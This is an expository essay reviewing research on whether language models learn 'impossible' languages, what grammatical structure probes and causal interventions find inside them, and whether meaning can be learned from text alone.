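In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of model on 12 languages from four families. They used translations of the same sentences, about 10 million words in English, and compared each language with shuffled and reversed versions of itself. In 11 of the 12, the real language had lower perplexity than every altered version throughout training. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens gave slightly lower perplexity, though the difference could easily be chance. Some of the gaps in French, Italian and Portuguese shrank during training.

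Yang and colleagues also found that some real languages were harder to learn than some altered ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) got a more negative result in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*. They trained GPT-2 on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of nine languages and on six altered versions of each language, which gave 54 comparisons. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of them, about what chance would give, and in most cases the two learning curves were nearly the same. Perplexity also varied more from one language to another than between a language and its altered versions. Ziv and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 does not systematically distinguish possible from impossible languages.

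The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both tried swapping neighbouring tokens, and the real version was easier to learn for 11 of 12 languages in one study and 8 of 9 in the other. Yang and colleagues mostly tested shuffles, while Ziv and colleagues also tested smaller changes, such as exchanging only the first and third tokens of each sentence. With that change, the real version was easier in only two of nine cases, but moving two tokens can hardly affect the average for a long sentence.

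Studies disagree about whether fully reversed text is harder for models to learn. Yang and colleagues found that it is, while Ziv and colleagues found the real language easier in only two of nine cases. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a large gap for English, with a final training loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 for ordinary text and 1.81 for reversed text, but each figure comes from a single training run.

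Ziv and colleagues list several technical differences that might explain the conflict:

- **Tokens.** Yang and colleagues' software split most languages into fragments of words, so shuffling could break up words as well as phrases. "Bookshelf" might end up as "books", "lf" and "he" in different places. Ziv and colleagues kept whole words together, which probably made their altered languages easier.
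- **Amount of text.** Ziv and colleagues used much more text and more than twice as many training steps. Since some of the gaps in the other study faded during training, longer training may remove them.
- **Start of training.** Yang and colleagues began with very small adjustments to the network and gradually increased them. Ziv and colleagues didn't.

Ziv and colleagues argue that a good measure of how easily a model learns shouldn't depend on choices like these. That seems right, but if the order of the learning curves changes with the set-up, the curves are equally weak evidence for their conclusion that GPT-2 lacks human biases and for the opposite conclusion.

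### Are only the disorderly languages hard?

Bowers and Mitchell think models struggle only with languages that are random or more complicated than real ones. A random shuffle leaves no word order to learn. A shuffle that depends on sentence length amounts to a separate language for each length, which would be harder for any learner than a single language. These failures therefore don't show a human-like bias. But they argue that a model that easily learns even one language people can't is the wrong model of how people learn.

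Bowers and Mitchell wrote that only two of Kallini's impossible languages were harder to learn than English. Futrell and Mahowald, two of Kallini's co-authors, reply that all of them were. They also say that a model can have useful biases and still be able to learn other things. Its biases may suit many other tasks as well as language.

Bowers and Mitchell are right about the random shuffle, since no learner could predict it well. Their point about length-dependent shuffles is also reasonable. Their argument is weaker for swapped neighbours, where one short rule covers every sentence, yet real languages were easier in 19 of the 21 cases across the two multilingual studies. They could reply that a model then also has to keep track of odd and even positions, but if GPT-2 found that difficult, the difficulty would itself be a bias towards real languages.

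Futrell and Mahowald are right that a model can be informative without matching people in every way. But "harder than English" describes both randomly shuffled text, where the gap is enormous, and the language with a marker placed by counting words, where it is tiny. The tiny gap is the one that bears on Chomsky's claim about rules of grammar.

### What people do with unnatural rules

People can learn some of these rules too. Musso, Moro and colleagues (2003), in *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct*, taught German speakers small samples of Italian or Japanese, with real rules and invented ones mixed in. One invented rule put the word for "not" after the third word of the sentence, and another formed a question by reversing the word order of the statement. The learners mastered both kinds of rule, though they responded faster on the real ones.

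Brain scans showed a clearer difference. Activity in Broca's area, a region long associated with language, increased as people improved on the real rules and decreased as they improved on the invented ones. The usual interpretation is that they learned the real rules as language and worked out the others as a puzzle. That fits the data, but the scans don't show that Broca's area handles only language or that this difference in its activity is inborn. The learners had spent their whole lives using rules based on phrases, which could also explain the difference.

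Mitchell and Bowers describe an earlier experiment by Smith and colleagues (1993) with Christopher, a man who had an extraordinary gift for languages but limited abilities elsewhere. He and a group of ordinary adults studied Epun, an invented language with some unnatural rules. All of them learned the natural parts. Only the ordinary adults learned to make a sentence negative by reversing the subject and verb, perhaps because they could use general reasoning where Christopher couldn't. Nobody learned the rule that put an emphasis marker on the third word.

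The adults in Smith's study failed to learn a third-word rule, while those in Musso's learned one. Since adults can evidently learn some "impossible" rules in a laboratory, a network's ability to learn them doesn't by itself set it apart from people. Chomsky claims that children could never acquire such rules in the ordinary way. Neither study shows what a child would do, and nobody can test the claim directly, because raising a child on an impossible language would be unethical. This makes it hard to compare people with models.

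### What "impossible" means

The experiments also use several kinds of odd language. An *unattested* language has a feature not found in any known language, which might be an accident of history. An *implausible* one goes against a strong tendency among the world's languages. An *impossible* one could not be acquired by any child as a native language. Ziv and colleagues define the term more narrowly, requiring that the language violate an inborn bias specific to language. They give the example of a version of English in which speakers say every sentence four times. Nobody talks like that, but we can't infer anything about grammar from its absence.

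In *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, Chemla and Nefdt (2024) trace the idea of impossible languages to Chomsky's suggestion that anyone who knew the content of universal grammar could design languages that fall outside it. They also mention a weaker version, in which people only have a strong bias against such languages. On that version, a model that learned them slowly would behave much like a person.

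Reversed English is a doubtful example of an impossible language. Reversal keeps the words of each phrase together, as in "bookshelf messy very his clean they", and a few real languages put the object first and the subject last. Ziv and colleagues concede that reversal doesn't directly conflict with hierarchical structure, but they call it impossible because it affects how words such as pronouns refer to others. A model learning reversed text easily is therefore weak evidence for Chomsky's charge. The counting rules are a much better test because they ignore phrases.

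To create unattested languages, Yang and colleagues rewrote the noun phrases in four languages so that four kinds of word always came in a fixed order. One version produced "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot", which uses an order that no known language has. Surprisingly, all the rewritten languages had lower perplexity than the originals, though the difference was not always significant. Yang and colleagues think the rewriting made the text more predictable by removing exceptions that real languages allow, such as "a beautiful five days".

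They then gave each model pairs of sentences, one in the real order and one rewritten, to test whether it assigned a higher probability to the order it had been trained on. In all four languages, models trained on the two unattested orders did this less reliably than models trained on the real languages. So these orders seemed easier for the same models when measured by perplexity, but harder to generalise when tested directly. Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, found a similar mismatch in versions of English and Japanese with implausible word orders. Bowers and Mitchell note that Xu's team warned that errors in their altered text might explain some of the difficulty.

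Perplexity is a poor measure of how easily a model learns a particular rule, because it depends on how predictable the text is and averages over many words that the rule doesn't affect.

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, raise a related doubt about surprisal. They compared "a glass of cold water" with "a glass of water cold" and "a glass of cold laptops". All eight models they tested were, on average, more surprised by sentences like the one about laptops than by those with the wrong word order. High surprisal alone therefore can't show whether a sentence has bad grammar or an odd meaning. The problem is smaller when researchers compare two versions of the same text, because both have the same meaning. Leivada and colleagues also use "impossible" for sentences that break the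 rules of English, even when the word order is normal in another language, as "water cold" is in French.

### An experiment that could settle it

*Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) proposes a research programme in four phases. Researchers would collect clear cases of possible and impossible languages, train models on matched pairs, and work out which biases explain the results and how these might correspond to human biases. They would then redesign the models to separate the two kinds of language better, and test them again. Kallini and Potts cite Hunter's pairs as candidates for the matched pairs.

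The most useful next step would be to run Hunter's comparison on two versions of the same sentences, with the marker equally far from the verb on average in both. Researchers should score the marker itself on new sentences where the two rules disagree, such as ones with longer objects than any in training. They should also count how many examples a model needs to learn each rule, and repeat the experiment with different tokens, languages and network designs. The Kallini, Yang and Ziv teams all used the smallest GPT-2, a design from 2019. Teaching the same two rules to adults would give a human comparison, though an imperfect one.

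If the models needed as many examples for the phrase rule as for the counting rule, Chomsky's charge would hold for those models on the kind of rule he cares about most. If they needed far fewer for the phrase rule, a general learner would have a bias that could help explain why human languages don't have rules based on counting words. Children might still have a stronger bias specific to language.

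A negative result for one network wouldn't show that all networks would fail. Kallini and Potts point out that current models have, in effect, perfect memory for long stretches of text, and suggest that limiting that memory might make them more like people. Chomsky has said that the models' inability to tell possible languages from impossible ones "can't be modified". A single redesigned network that reliably learned phrase rules faster than counting rules would prove him wrong.

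## What grammar is found inside trained models

In 1957 Chomsky used two nonsense sentences to argue that grammar can't be a matter of statistics. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" isn't, but as far as he knew nobody had ever said either. He concluded that any statistical model would have to treat them as equally remote from English.

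Many critics of language models still reason this way. Futrell and Mahowald set out the argument in four steps, which in plainer words are:

1. A language is a system that generates sentences from underlying structures.
2. Language models are statistical models that learn from strings of words.
3. Chomsky showed that statistics about strings can't describe such a system.
4. So language models don't model language.

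They reply that step 4 doesn't follow, because a system that learns from strings may still represent something other than strings. Children learn from sound waves, but nobody infers that they can represent only sounds.

Chomsky's example works against a model that only counts which words have occurred side by side. It fails against a model that also sorts words into classes by the company they keep. Suppose such a model has learned these chances of one class following another:

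- "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously": adjective to adjective 0.1, adjective to noun 0.6, noun to verb 0.3, verb to adverb 0.1. The product is 0.0018.
- "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless": adverb to verb 0.1, verb to noun 0.1, noun to adjective 0.01, adjective to adjective 0.1. The product is 0.00001.

If the first word is left out of the calculation, the model assigns the grammatical sentence 180 times the probability of the ungrammatical one, though it has seen neither. This model doesn't group words into phrases, but a statistical model can. For example, a probabilistic grammar might give every noun phrase a 5% chance of containing a relative clause, which contains noun phrases itself. Since statistical models can be hierarchical, researchers have to test experimentally whether a particular network has learned any hierarchy.

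The probability a model gives a whole sentence doesn't show whether the model treats it as grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald note that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹, 64 times higher than the roughly 2⁻⁵⁵ it gives the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired", because "crustaceans" and "expired" are rare words. Minimal pairs avoid this problem, but a network can pass them for the wrong reasons, as the 5-gram models did. Researchers have therefore started to look inside the networks.

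### Reading grammar off a network

As a Transformer processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple formula for predicting some property of the sentence from these activations, such as whether the sentence is grammatical.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used a very simple probe. They averaged the activations for a set of grammatical sentences and subtracted the average for a set of ungrammatical ones. Suppose each sentence had only two activations, and the averages were (1, 2) for grammatical sentences and (−1, −2) for ungrammatical ones. The difference, (2, 4), is a direction that points from ungrammatical sentences towards grammatical ones. For a new sentence with activations (3, −1), the probe calculates 2 × 3 + 4 × (−1) = 2. The result is above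 zero, so the probe classifies the sentence as grammatical.

Li and Kim tried this on 25 models and found that a direction fitted to one kind of error often detected other kinds too. As a control, they applied the probes to the word just before the error, such as "dogs" in "These dogs likes to jump". The probes did about as well there as ones fitted to randomly shuffled labels, as expected, since no error had appeared yet.

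Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, made their bad sentences automatically by inserting, deleting or shuffling words in 50,000 ordinary English sentences. On three English grammar benchmarks, the probe separated good sentences from bad better than the network's probabilities did. The probabilities did better than the probe on pairs of grammatical sentences that differed only in plausibility. The probe therefore seems to detect something closer to grammar alone, which helps with a problem that Leivada and colleagues raised, that surprisal mixes up bad grammar with odd meaning.

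Wang and colleagues also tried the English probe on other languages. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Each score is the chance that a randomly chosen good sentence ranks above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing would give 0.50.

| Language | Ranking by probability | Ranking by the English probe |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 |
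| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 |

These scores are far from perfect. Gemma-2-9B showed some of the largest gains, while the probe's advantage with the smallest model ranged from zero to 0.15. On Dutch minimal pairs, the probabilities beat the probe in all four models. Still, the probe had learned only from damaged English, so these networks must represent errors in different languages in partly the same way. These results count against Katzir's claim that the distinction between ungrammatical and unlikely is "entirely foreign" to language models.

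A probe can show that information about grammar is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, a passenger can judge a car's speed from the engine noise, but soundproofing the engine wouldn't slow the car. A causal intervention can provide stronger evidence. Researchers change the activations, and if the output changes too, those activations affect what the network predicts.

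### Moving a gap from one sentence to another

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, used interventions to study the link between fillers and gaps in seven constructions. Three of them are:

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him. |
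| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy. |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy. |

After "liked", the network should expect a full stop if there is a gap, and an object if there isn't. Boguraev and colleagues trained a procedure to find a single direction in the activations that carries this difference. They then ran the network on a sentence with a gap and one without, and copied only that component across:

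new activations = **b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**)**a**

Here **b** stands for the activations of the sentence without a gap, **s** for those of the sentence with one, and **a** for the direction, which has length 1. If **b** is (3, 1), **s** is (7, 5) and **a** is (0, 1), the result is (3, 5), so only the second number of **b** changes. If the direction encodes the gap, this change should make a network that has processed "It was clear that the man liked" give a full stop a much higher probability.

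The important test was to find the direction using six constructions and apply it to the seventh. In Pythia models, this shifted predictions towards the gap far more than it shifted predictions in two controls. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other compared verbs like "ran", which need no object, with verbs like "liked". Like the seven constructions, the second control ends in a choice between a full stop and an object, so the direction must do more than make full stops likely.

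This result bears on Lewis's doubt about whether a population can be said to use one grammar rather than another that produces the same sentences with the same meanings. One grammar of English might have a single rule for gaps, and another a separate rule for each construction. Researchers can't tell these grammars apart from the sentences alone, but intervening on a network can help them do so. Pythia looks closer to the grammar with a single rule.

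The match is imperfect, though. Transfer was weaker when the direction came from sentences about people ("who") and was tested on sentences about things ("what"), even within one construction, and standard accounts of gaps give no role to that difference. Transfer also tended to be stronger from common constructions to rarer ones than the reverse, with some exceptions. A direction from one-clause sentences lost its effect at the first verb of a two-clause sentence, then regained some of it by the second. All the sentences were in English and came from templates, so ordinary text might give different results.

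Futrell and Mahowald warn that a flexible enough intervention method can also find structure that isn't there, because researchers train it to produce the output they are looking for. The controls and the test on a new construction make that less likely here.

### Grammatical features that languages share

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues looked for concepts like "plural" and "past tense" in the language models Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. This sparsity makes each feature easier to interpret than a single activation value.

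For each grammatical concept in each of 23 languages, researchers identified the 32 features that most affected a probe. Languages shared up to half of these features. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that have gender, although over 90% of Llama's training text is English. When the researchers removed every feature that at least two languages shared, the probes' average accuracy on Llama fell to 61%, close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features had nearly the same effect.

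That part of the experiment shows only what the probes depend on, so Brinkmann and colleagues also changed features while Llama translated sentences among English, French, German and Turkish. Turning up a single feature often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without affecting the other two. This didn't always work, and the feature often needed a value far outside its normal range, which sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that had a large effect on a probe had little effect on what the model wrote, which is a good reason not to rely on probes alone.

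### Asking a model about grammar

Researchers can also ask a chatbot to analyse a sentence. Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023), in *Large linguistic models*, a paper they expanded in 2025, asked four models to draw tree diagrams of newly written sentences. One was "Eliza wanted her cast out", in which Eliza wants either to expel someone or to have a plaster cast removed. Three linguistics students marked the answers, and the majority decided. OpenAI's o1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, did much better than the other three:

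| Task (30 sentences each) | o1 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw both readings of an ambiguous sentence | 63% | 33% or less |
| Draw a phrase inside another of the same type | 87% | about 36% |
| Show where a moved word came from | 93% | 20% to 27% |

Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, reached the opposite conclusion after giving 26 prompts to a later OpenAI model, o3-mini-high. When they asked it for an ungrammatical sentence, it gave "Who did who see?", which is fine as a question about two people. In a list of 16 sentences, it recognized all 11 bad ones but also rejected three of the five good ones. It correctly classified only one of ten borderline sentences as "partially acceptable".

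Some of these are clear failures, but others are doubtful. The model accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which makes no sense, but people tend to accept such sentences at first too, which is why linguists call them illusions. One of the "good" sentences it rejected was "John likes Mary's picture of himself", which textbooks often mark as bad. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that they had no human scores for comparison. Such details can matter, as they did in the earlier dispute over GPT-3. When Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, 2024) gave models the same prompt that people had seen, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but one model.

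Newer models can answer at least some of the questions that o3-mini-high got wrong. "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" is grammatical if "dog" can be a verb meaning "follow". It then means that dogs which other dogs follow also follow dogs. Murphy and colleagues replaced "dog" with an invented word, "glart", and added a sixth word that has no place in the sentence. o3-mini-high wrongly called the result grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald gave the prompt to Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, which answered correctly, with a sensible caveat about how the invented verb might work. They don't generally recommend judging models on single prompts, and one correct answer is little evidence of how reliable the model is. Performance also varies by language. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* reports that GPT-4 was right on 83% of English sentences in which one question word fills a gap on both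 sides of "and", but on only 29% of the Norwegian ones.

It isn't clear that any of these questions test grammar. Lupyan points out that a five-year-old can use language very well without being able to draw a tree or explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical. Similarly, models that have only learned to predict text seem unable to give explicit judgements, even when they assign higher probabilities to good sentences than to bad ones. In Lupyan's preliminary tests, models became able to separate grammar from meaning on request after a little extra training on following instructions, which included no examples of grammar judgements.

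The same point weakens the evidence from the models' successes. Models are trained on linguistics textbooks, so o1 may have learned to draw syntax trees from them, as students do. Testing it on new sentences rules out memorized answers but not a learned technique, and a model might use different parts of its network to discuss a sentence than to write one. Both studies are evidence about how well models do linguistics, but only weak evidence about the grammar behind their ordinary writing.

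### Do unlike mechanisms matter?

Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the language abilities of humans vs large language models*, warn that a task that reveals an underlying ability in people may not reveal it in a model. For example, someone who can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head must have an unusual memory, but we wouldn't conclude this about a pocket calculator that does the same. Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, go further and argue that models lack competence in the human sense, so researchers shouldn't use tests of human competence to draw similar conclusions about models. They accept that tests of performance can measure what models do.

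Futrell and Mahowald's main reply is what Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle. An easy problem, such as sorting a list of numbers, has dozens of good solutions. A solution to a hard problem has to satisfy many constraints at once, so there are probably few of them, and different systems should end up with similar ones. In vision, for example, networks trained to recognize objects developed edge detectors much like those in the brain. Resnik, in a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, doubts that this carries over to language. He thinks language breaks down into very distinct subproblems, which would leave more room for different solutions.

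The principle makes similar mechanisms plausible but can't show that they exist. The interventions are more direct evidence because they test part of the process as well as the output. They suggest that the models' mechanisms partly resemble what linguists describe. The mechanisms may also resemble those in people. People reuse a sentence structure they have just heard more readily when some of the words repeat, and Pythia's gap mechanism also transferred better between sentences when the fillers were alike. This parallel is loose, and researchers can't check it by doing the same intervention in a human brain.

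Callegari and Simonsen are right that good output doesn't establish human-like competence, but a network that works differently from people can still be informative. Sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by using echoes, and Futrell and Mahowald think a dolphin scientist would learn a lot from a shark. The shark would show, for example, that finding prey doesn't require echoes. Researchers can likewise use networks to test supposed requirements for grammar.

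### Which view gains from this?

Futrell and Mahowald give the usage-based side more of the credit for language models' success. Researchers in that tradition had long tried to build models that learn language from patterns of use, but the great weakness of those models was combining words into phrases inside phrases. Language models have largely overcome that weakness. Generative linguists didn't expect this kind of learner to succeed, so its success alone is no evidence for their theories.

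That seems fair as a judgement about learning, but what researchers find inside the networks also matters. Generative linguists have long treated questions, clefts and relative clauses as having the same underlying structure, and Pythia's partly shared mechanism supports that grouping. It doesn't support only their theory, because many other linguists also think these constructions have a lot in common, and nobody has shown that Pythia does anything like Merge. The effects of frequency and of "who" versus "what" seem closer to the usage-based view, in which general patterns grow out of common phrases and keep traces of their words.

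The structure partly supports both views, but it is no evidence that grammar is inborn, because these networks started with random weights and were trained on far more words than a child hears. A better test of the two views would use constructions that generative and usage-based theories group differently and check which grouping the transfer follows.

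## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

A network could learn every rule of English grammar and still have no way to tell a coconut from a rope. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a model trained only on text must stay in that position, however much text it gets. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.)

### The octopus and the bear

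In plainer words than theirs, the argument runs:

1. Form is the observable side of language.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. When someone speaks, it links their words to what they intend to communicate.
3. Understanding a sentence means getting from its form to that intention. Listeners rely on the sentence's conventional meaning and on what they know about the speaker and the situation.
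4. A text contains only form.
5. Nobody can learn a relation from examples of only one side of it.
6. So a model trained only on text can't learn meaning.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is brilliant at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A, posing as B.

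The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, the octopus can't build one, because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It congratulates A on the idea, as B often did. A is satisfied, but Bender and Koller think that only A gives the reply its meaning. Finally, when a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon, the octopus has nothing useful to suggest.

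That ending is also a prediction, and it has held up poorly. Bender and Koller sent GPT-2 a similar plea about a bear and got useless replies, but current chatbots give sensible advice. This isn't quite a fair test of the story, because chatbots are trained on a great deal of text about bears, while the octopus had only two people's gossip to learn from. Good advice also doesn't prove that a model has learned what a bear is, but defenders of the argument can no longer cite bad replies as evidence.

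Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) point out in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that Bender and Koller's main claim is about what a model can *learn* of the relation between words and things. Whether its words refer to things even without such learning is a separate question. The dispute about learning is mostly over premises 2 and 5.

### Does a word's sound give its meaning away?

Premise 5 relies on arbitrariness. A driver abroad can guess what a road sign with a leaping deer is about because the picture looks like a deer. If words resembled their meanings, their forms would also contain clues to what they mean. If Saussure was right that they mostly don't, a learner can learn from text only how words relate to other words.

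The best-known exception is the bouba/kiki effect, people's tendency to match the invented word "bouba" with a rounded shape and "kiki" with a spiky one. Ćwiek, Fuchs and colleagues (2022) tested it on 917 speakers of 25 languages in *The bouba/kiki effect is robust across cultures and writing systems*. Each person heard the words separately and picked a shape for each. The researchers estimated that both choices matched the effect for 72% of people (95% interval: 56% to 82%). They compared this with a cautious baseline of 50%, although two independent guesses would both be right only 25% of the time.

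In 17 of the 25 languages, reliably more than half of speakers matched "bouba" to the round shape and "kiki" to the spiky one. Fewer than half of the Romanian, Mandarin and Turkish speakers did, though those samples were too small to rule out that most speakers of these languages would. On the first word people heard, speakers of 22 languages reliably matched "bouba" to the round shape, but speakers of only 11 reliably matched "kiki" to the spiky one.

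The shapes of the letters might explain the effect, since "b" and "o" look rounder than "k" and "i". To check, the researchers asked other people to match the written words to the shapes by appearance alone, in nine other scripts. The effect in the listening test wasn't reliably stronger for scripts whose letters matched the shapes better. However, most of the listeners spoke some English, so the Roman alphabet could still have influenced their answers.

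Other results are weaker. Styles and Gawne (2017), in *When Does Maluma/Takete Fail?*, tested 24 speakers of Syuba, a language of Nepal, on similar words, and only 11 made the match. In *The influence of iconicity and autistic traits on novel word learning*, people in four countries remembered invented words better when the sound suited the picture, by 0.18 to 0.31 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call a small effect.

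Real vocabularies show similar tendencies. Blasi, Wichmann and colleagues (2016) compared up to 100 basic words across nearly two-thirds of the world's languages. According to their abstract, quoted in Language Log's *Common language*, a considerable proportion of these words tend to contain particular sounds on every continent. Words for "nose" tend to have an "n", words for "tongue" an "l", words for "small" an "i", and words for "full" a "p" or "b". This geographic spread suggests that many of the links arose independently rather than by inheritance or borrowing. English fits only one of the four, "nose", so the tendency is a poor guide to any single language. Some links are negative. For example, words for "skin" are unusually unlikely to contain an "m", according to *The sound of swearing*.

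People can use the sound of an unfamiliar word as a slight clue to its meaning. Hayakawa and Marian (2023), in *Sound-meaning associations allow listeners to infer the meaning of foreign language words*, played English speakers pairs of opposites from nine languages they didn't know. In every language, the listeners matched the words to their meanings more often than chance would predict.

To see how little information this is, treat the bouba/kiki task as a single choice between two ways of pairing words with shapes. A listener needs one bit to make that choice, the same amount as a flag carries in the lookout's game. If the sound leads to the right pairing 72% of the time, it supplies

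1 − H(0.72) = 1 − 0.86 = 0.14 bits

where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. And researchers chose "bouba" and "kiki" because they show the effect well.

A text model mostly can't use even this small clue. The driver could interpret the deer sign only because they had seen a deer. Likewise, "bouba" suggests roundness only to someone who has experienced both the sound and round things. A text model has experienced neither, and it often doesn't receive the separate letters of a word because its software cuts text into tokens. It could still learn that words with certain spellings appear near words like "round", but it would only be learning another relation among words. So the exceptions to arbitrariness are real and interesting for the history of language, but they do little to weaken premise 5.

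### Distances without a compass

A better reply to premise 5 starts from how much relations among words can reveal. Suppose you have to draw a map of some towns and know only the distances between them. Alby is 4 km from Barton and 3 km from Colby, and Barton is 5 km from Colby.

Alby can go anywhere on the page, and Barton anywhere on a circle of radius 4 km around Alby. Colby has to be 3 km from Alby and 5 km from Barton, which leaves two points, one on each side of the line through Alby and Barton. Choosing between them is the last choice. If Denby is 5 km from Barton, 8 km from Colby and about 8.5 km from Alby, only one point on the page fits.

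The finished map has the right shape, but you don't know which way is north, and it may be a mirror image. To use it, you need anchors, which are towns on the map that you can identify on the ground. Finding Alby and Barton gives you the map's position and rotation, and finding Colby shows whether you need to flip it. With those three anchors you can find Denby and every other town, even if there are a thousand.

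Three anchors are enough for a flat map as long as they aren't in a straight line. In general, a map with *n* dimensions needs *n* + 1, so a three-dimensional space of colours would need four. Models represent words as lists of numbers with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a whole vocabulary might need many more anchors than a map of towns, though a single subject such as colour or direction may need only a few.

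You might not even need anchors if you had an unlabelled aerial photograph of the same three towns. The 3 km and 4 km sides meet only at Alby, so you could match the map to the photograph by its shape. This wouldn't work if the towns were all the same distance apart. Similarly, someone could work out what red meant from the lookout's log only if they already knew that fish were more common on one side.

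The octopus has no anchors and no photograph, so a strict version of premise 5 still holds. Relations among words don't by themselves connect any word to a thing. But the premise may overstate the gap, because a learner that already knows how words relate to each other might need only a few examples to connect them all to things.

This matters only if text contains something like a map, and there is some evidence that it does. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) describes research that recovered some properties of real geographical maps from data on which words occur together. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compares text models' representations of colour words with a colour space in which distances reflect how different the colours look to people. The match was partial, and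 was better for warm colours than for cool ones.

One explanation is that the people who write have bodies, and their writing reflects what they perceive, such as that orange is close to red. In *Generative Emergent Communication*, Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) extend this idea to society as a whole. They hypothesize that people encode their experience of the world in language and that a language model decodes part of it. They support this with a mathematical framework rather than an experiment, but the basic idea is plausible and would explain why a learner without eyes could recover something about colour.

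### Telling GPT-3 which way is north

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a text model that is shown a few words matched to directions or colours can match other words correctly. They represented each direction as a grid of 0s with a single 1, so that a 1 in the top right corner meant "northeast". They represented colours as RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue, so that red is (255, 0, 0).

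The researchers put examples of some words in the prompt and asked the model about others. The prompt might include grids for north and east, and the model would then have to name south and west. For colours, the prompt included the basic ones and shades of red, and the model had to name shades such as navy blue. The researchers did not change the model's weights during the test.

GPT-3 might have remembered colour codes from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also used rotated worlds, in which every word moved to a new place but kept its relations to the others. If someone points east and tells you it's north, you will conclude that south is to the west. A model that relies on relations should make the same adjustment, while one that relies on memory should fail. In a third kind of world, they assigned words to places at random, so the examples gave no information about where the other words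 belonged.

The table shows how often GPT-3's first answer was right for words missing from its examples:

| | True world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing among words of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, etc. | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

The main result is the close match between the true and rotated worlds, which memorization can't easily explain. With three attempts, GPT-3 got 64% of the spatial words and 60% of the compass directions right in the true world. Four much smaller GPT-2 models did little or no better than guessing on the directions.

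But 28% isn't far above 16%, and the scoring was lenient. "Red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red", which may explain why GPT-3 got as many as 11% of the colours right in a random world. Any version of this experiment would also be limited because the grids and colour codes are text too, so GPT-3 was matching one set of symbols to another with the same structure. It had the sort of map that anchors can complete, at least in part, but the experiment didn't show it any actual colours.

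### Meaning as a word's role

The cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill object to premise 2. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), they argue that much of a word's meaning is its conceptual role, or how the concept behind it relates to other concepts in the mind. On this view, someone's concept of a nephew depends on its connections to their concepts of a brother, sister, son and uncle, and on the conclusions they draw from it.

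Piantadosi and Hill argue that meaning can't consist only of reference. "Unicorn" and "dragon" don't refer to anything, yet they mean different things. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but someone can understand both phrases without realizing this. If meaning consists largely of how concepts relate to each other, a text model could learn much of it, because the way people use words reflects those relations. Piantadosi and Hill add that researchers can't tell whether a model has such meanings from its design or training data alone, and have to study how its internal states relate to each other.

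Their view works well for "nephew", "checkmate" and "Tuesday". Someone who knows that Tuesday comes after Monday, before Wednesday and early in the working week knows nearly everything about it. But they might still not know whether today is Tuesday, and they couldn't work it out from how the days relate to each other.

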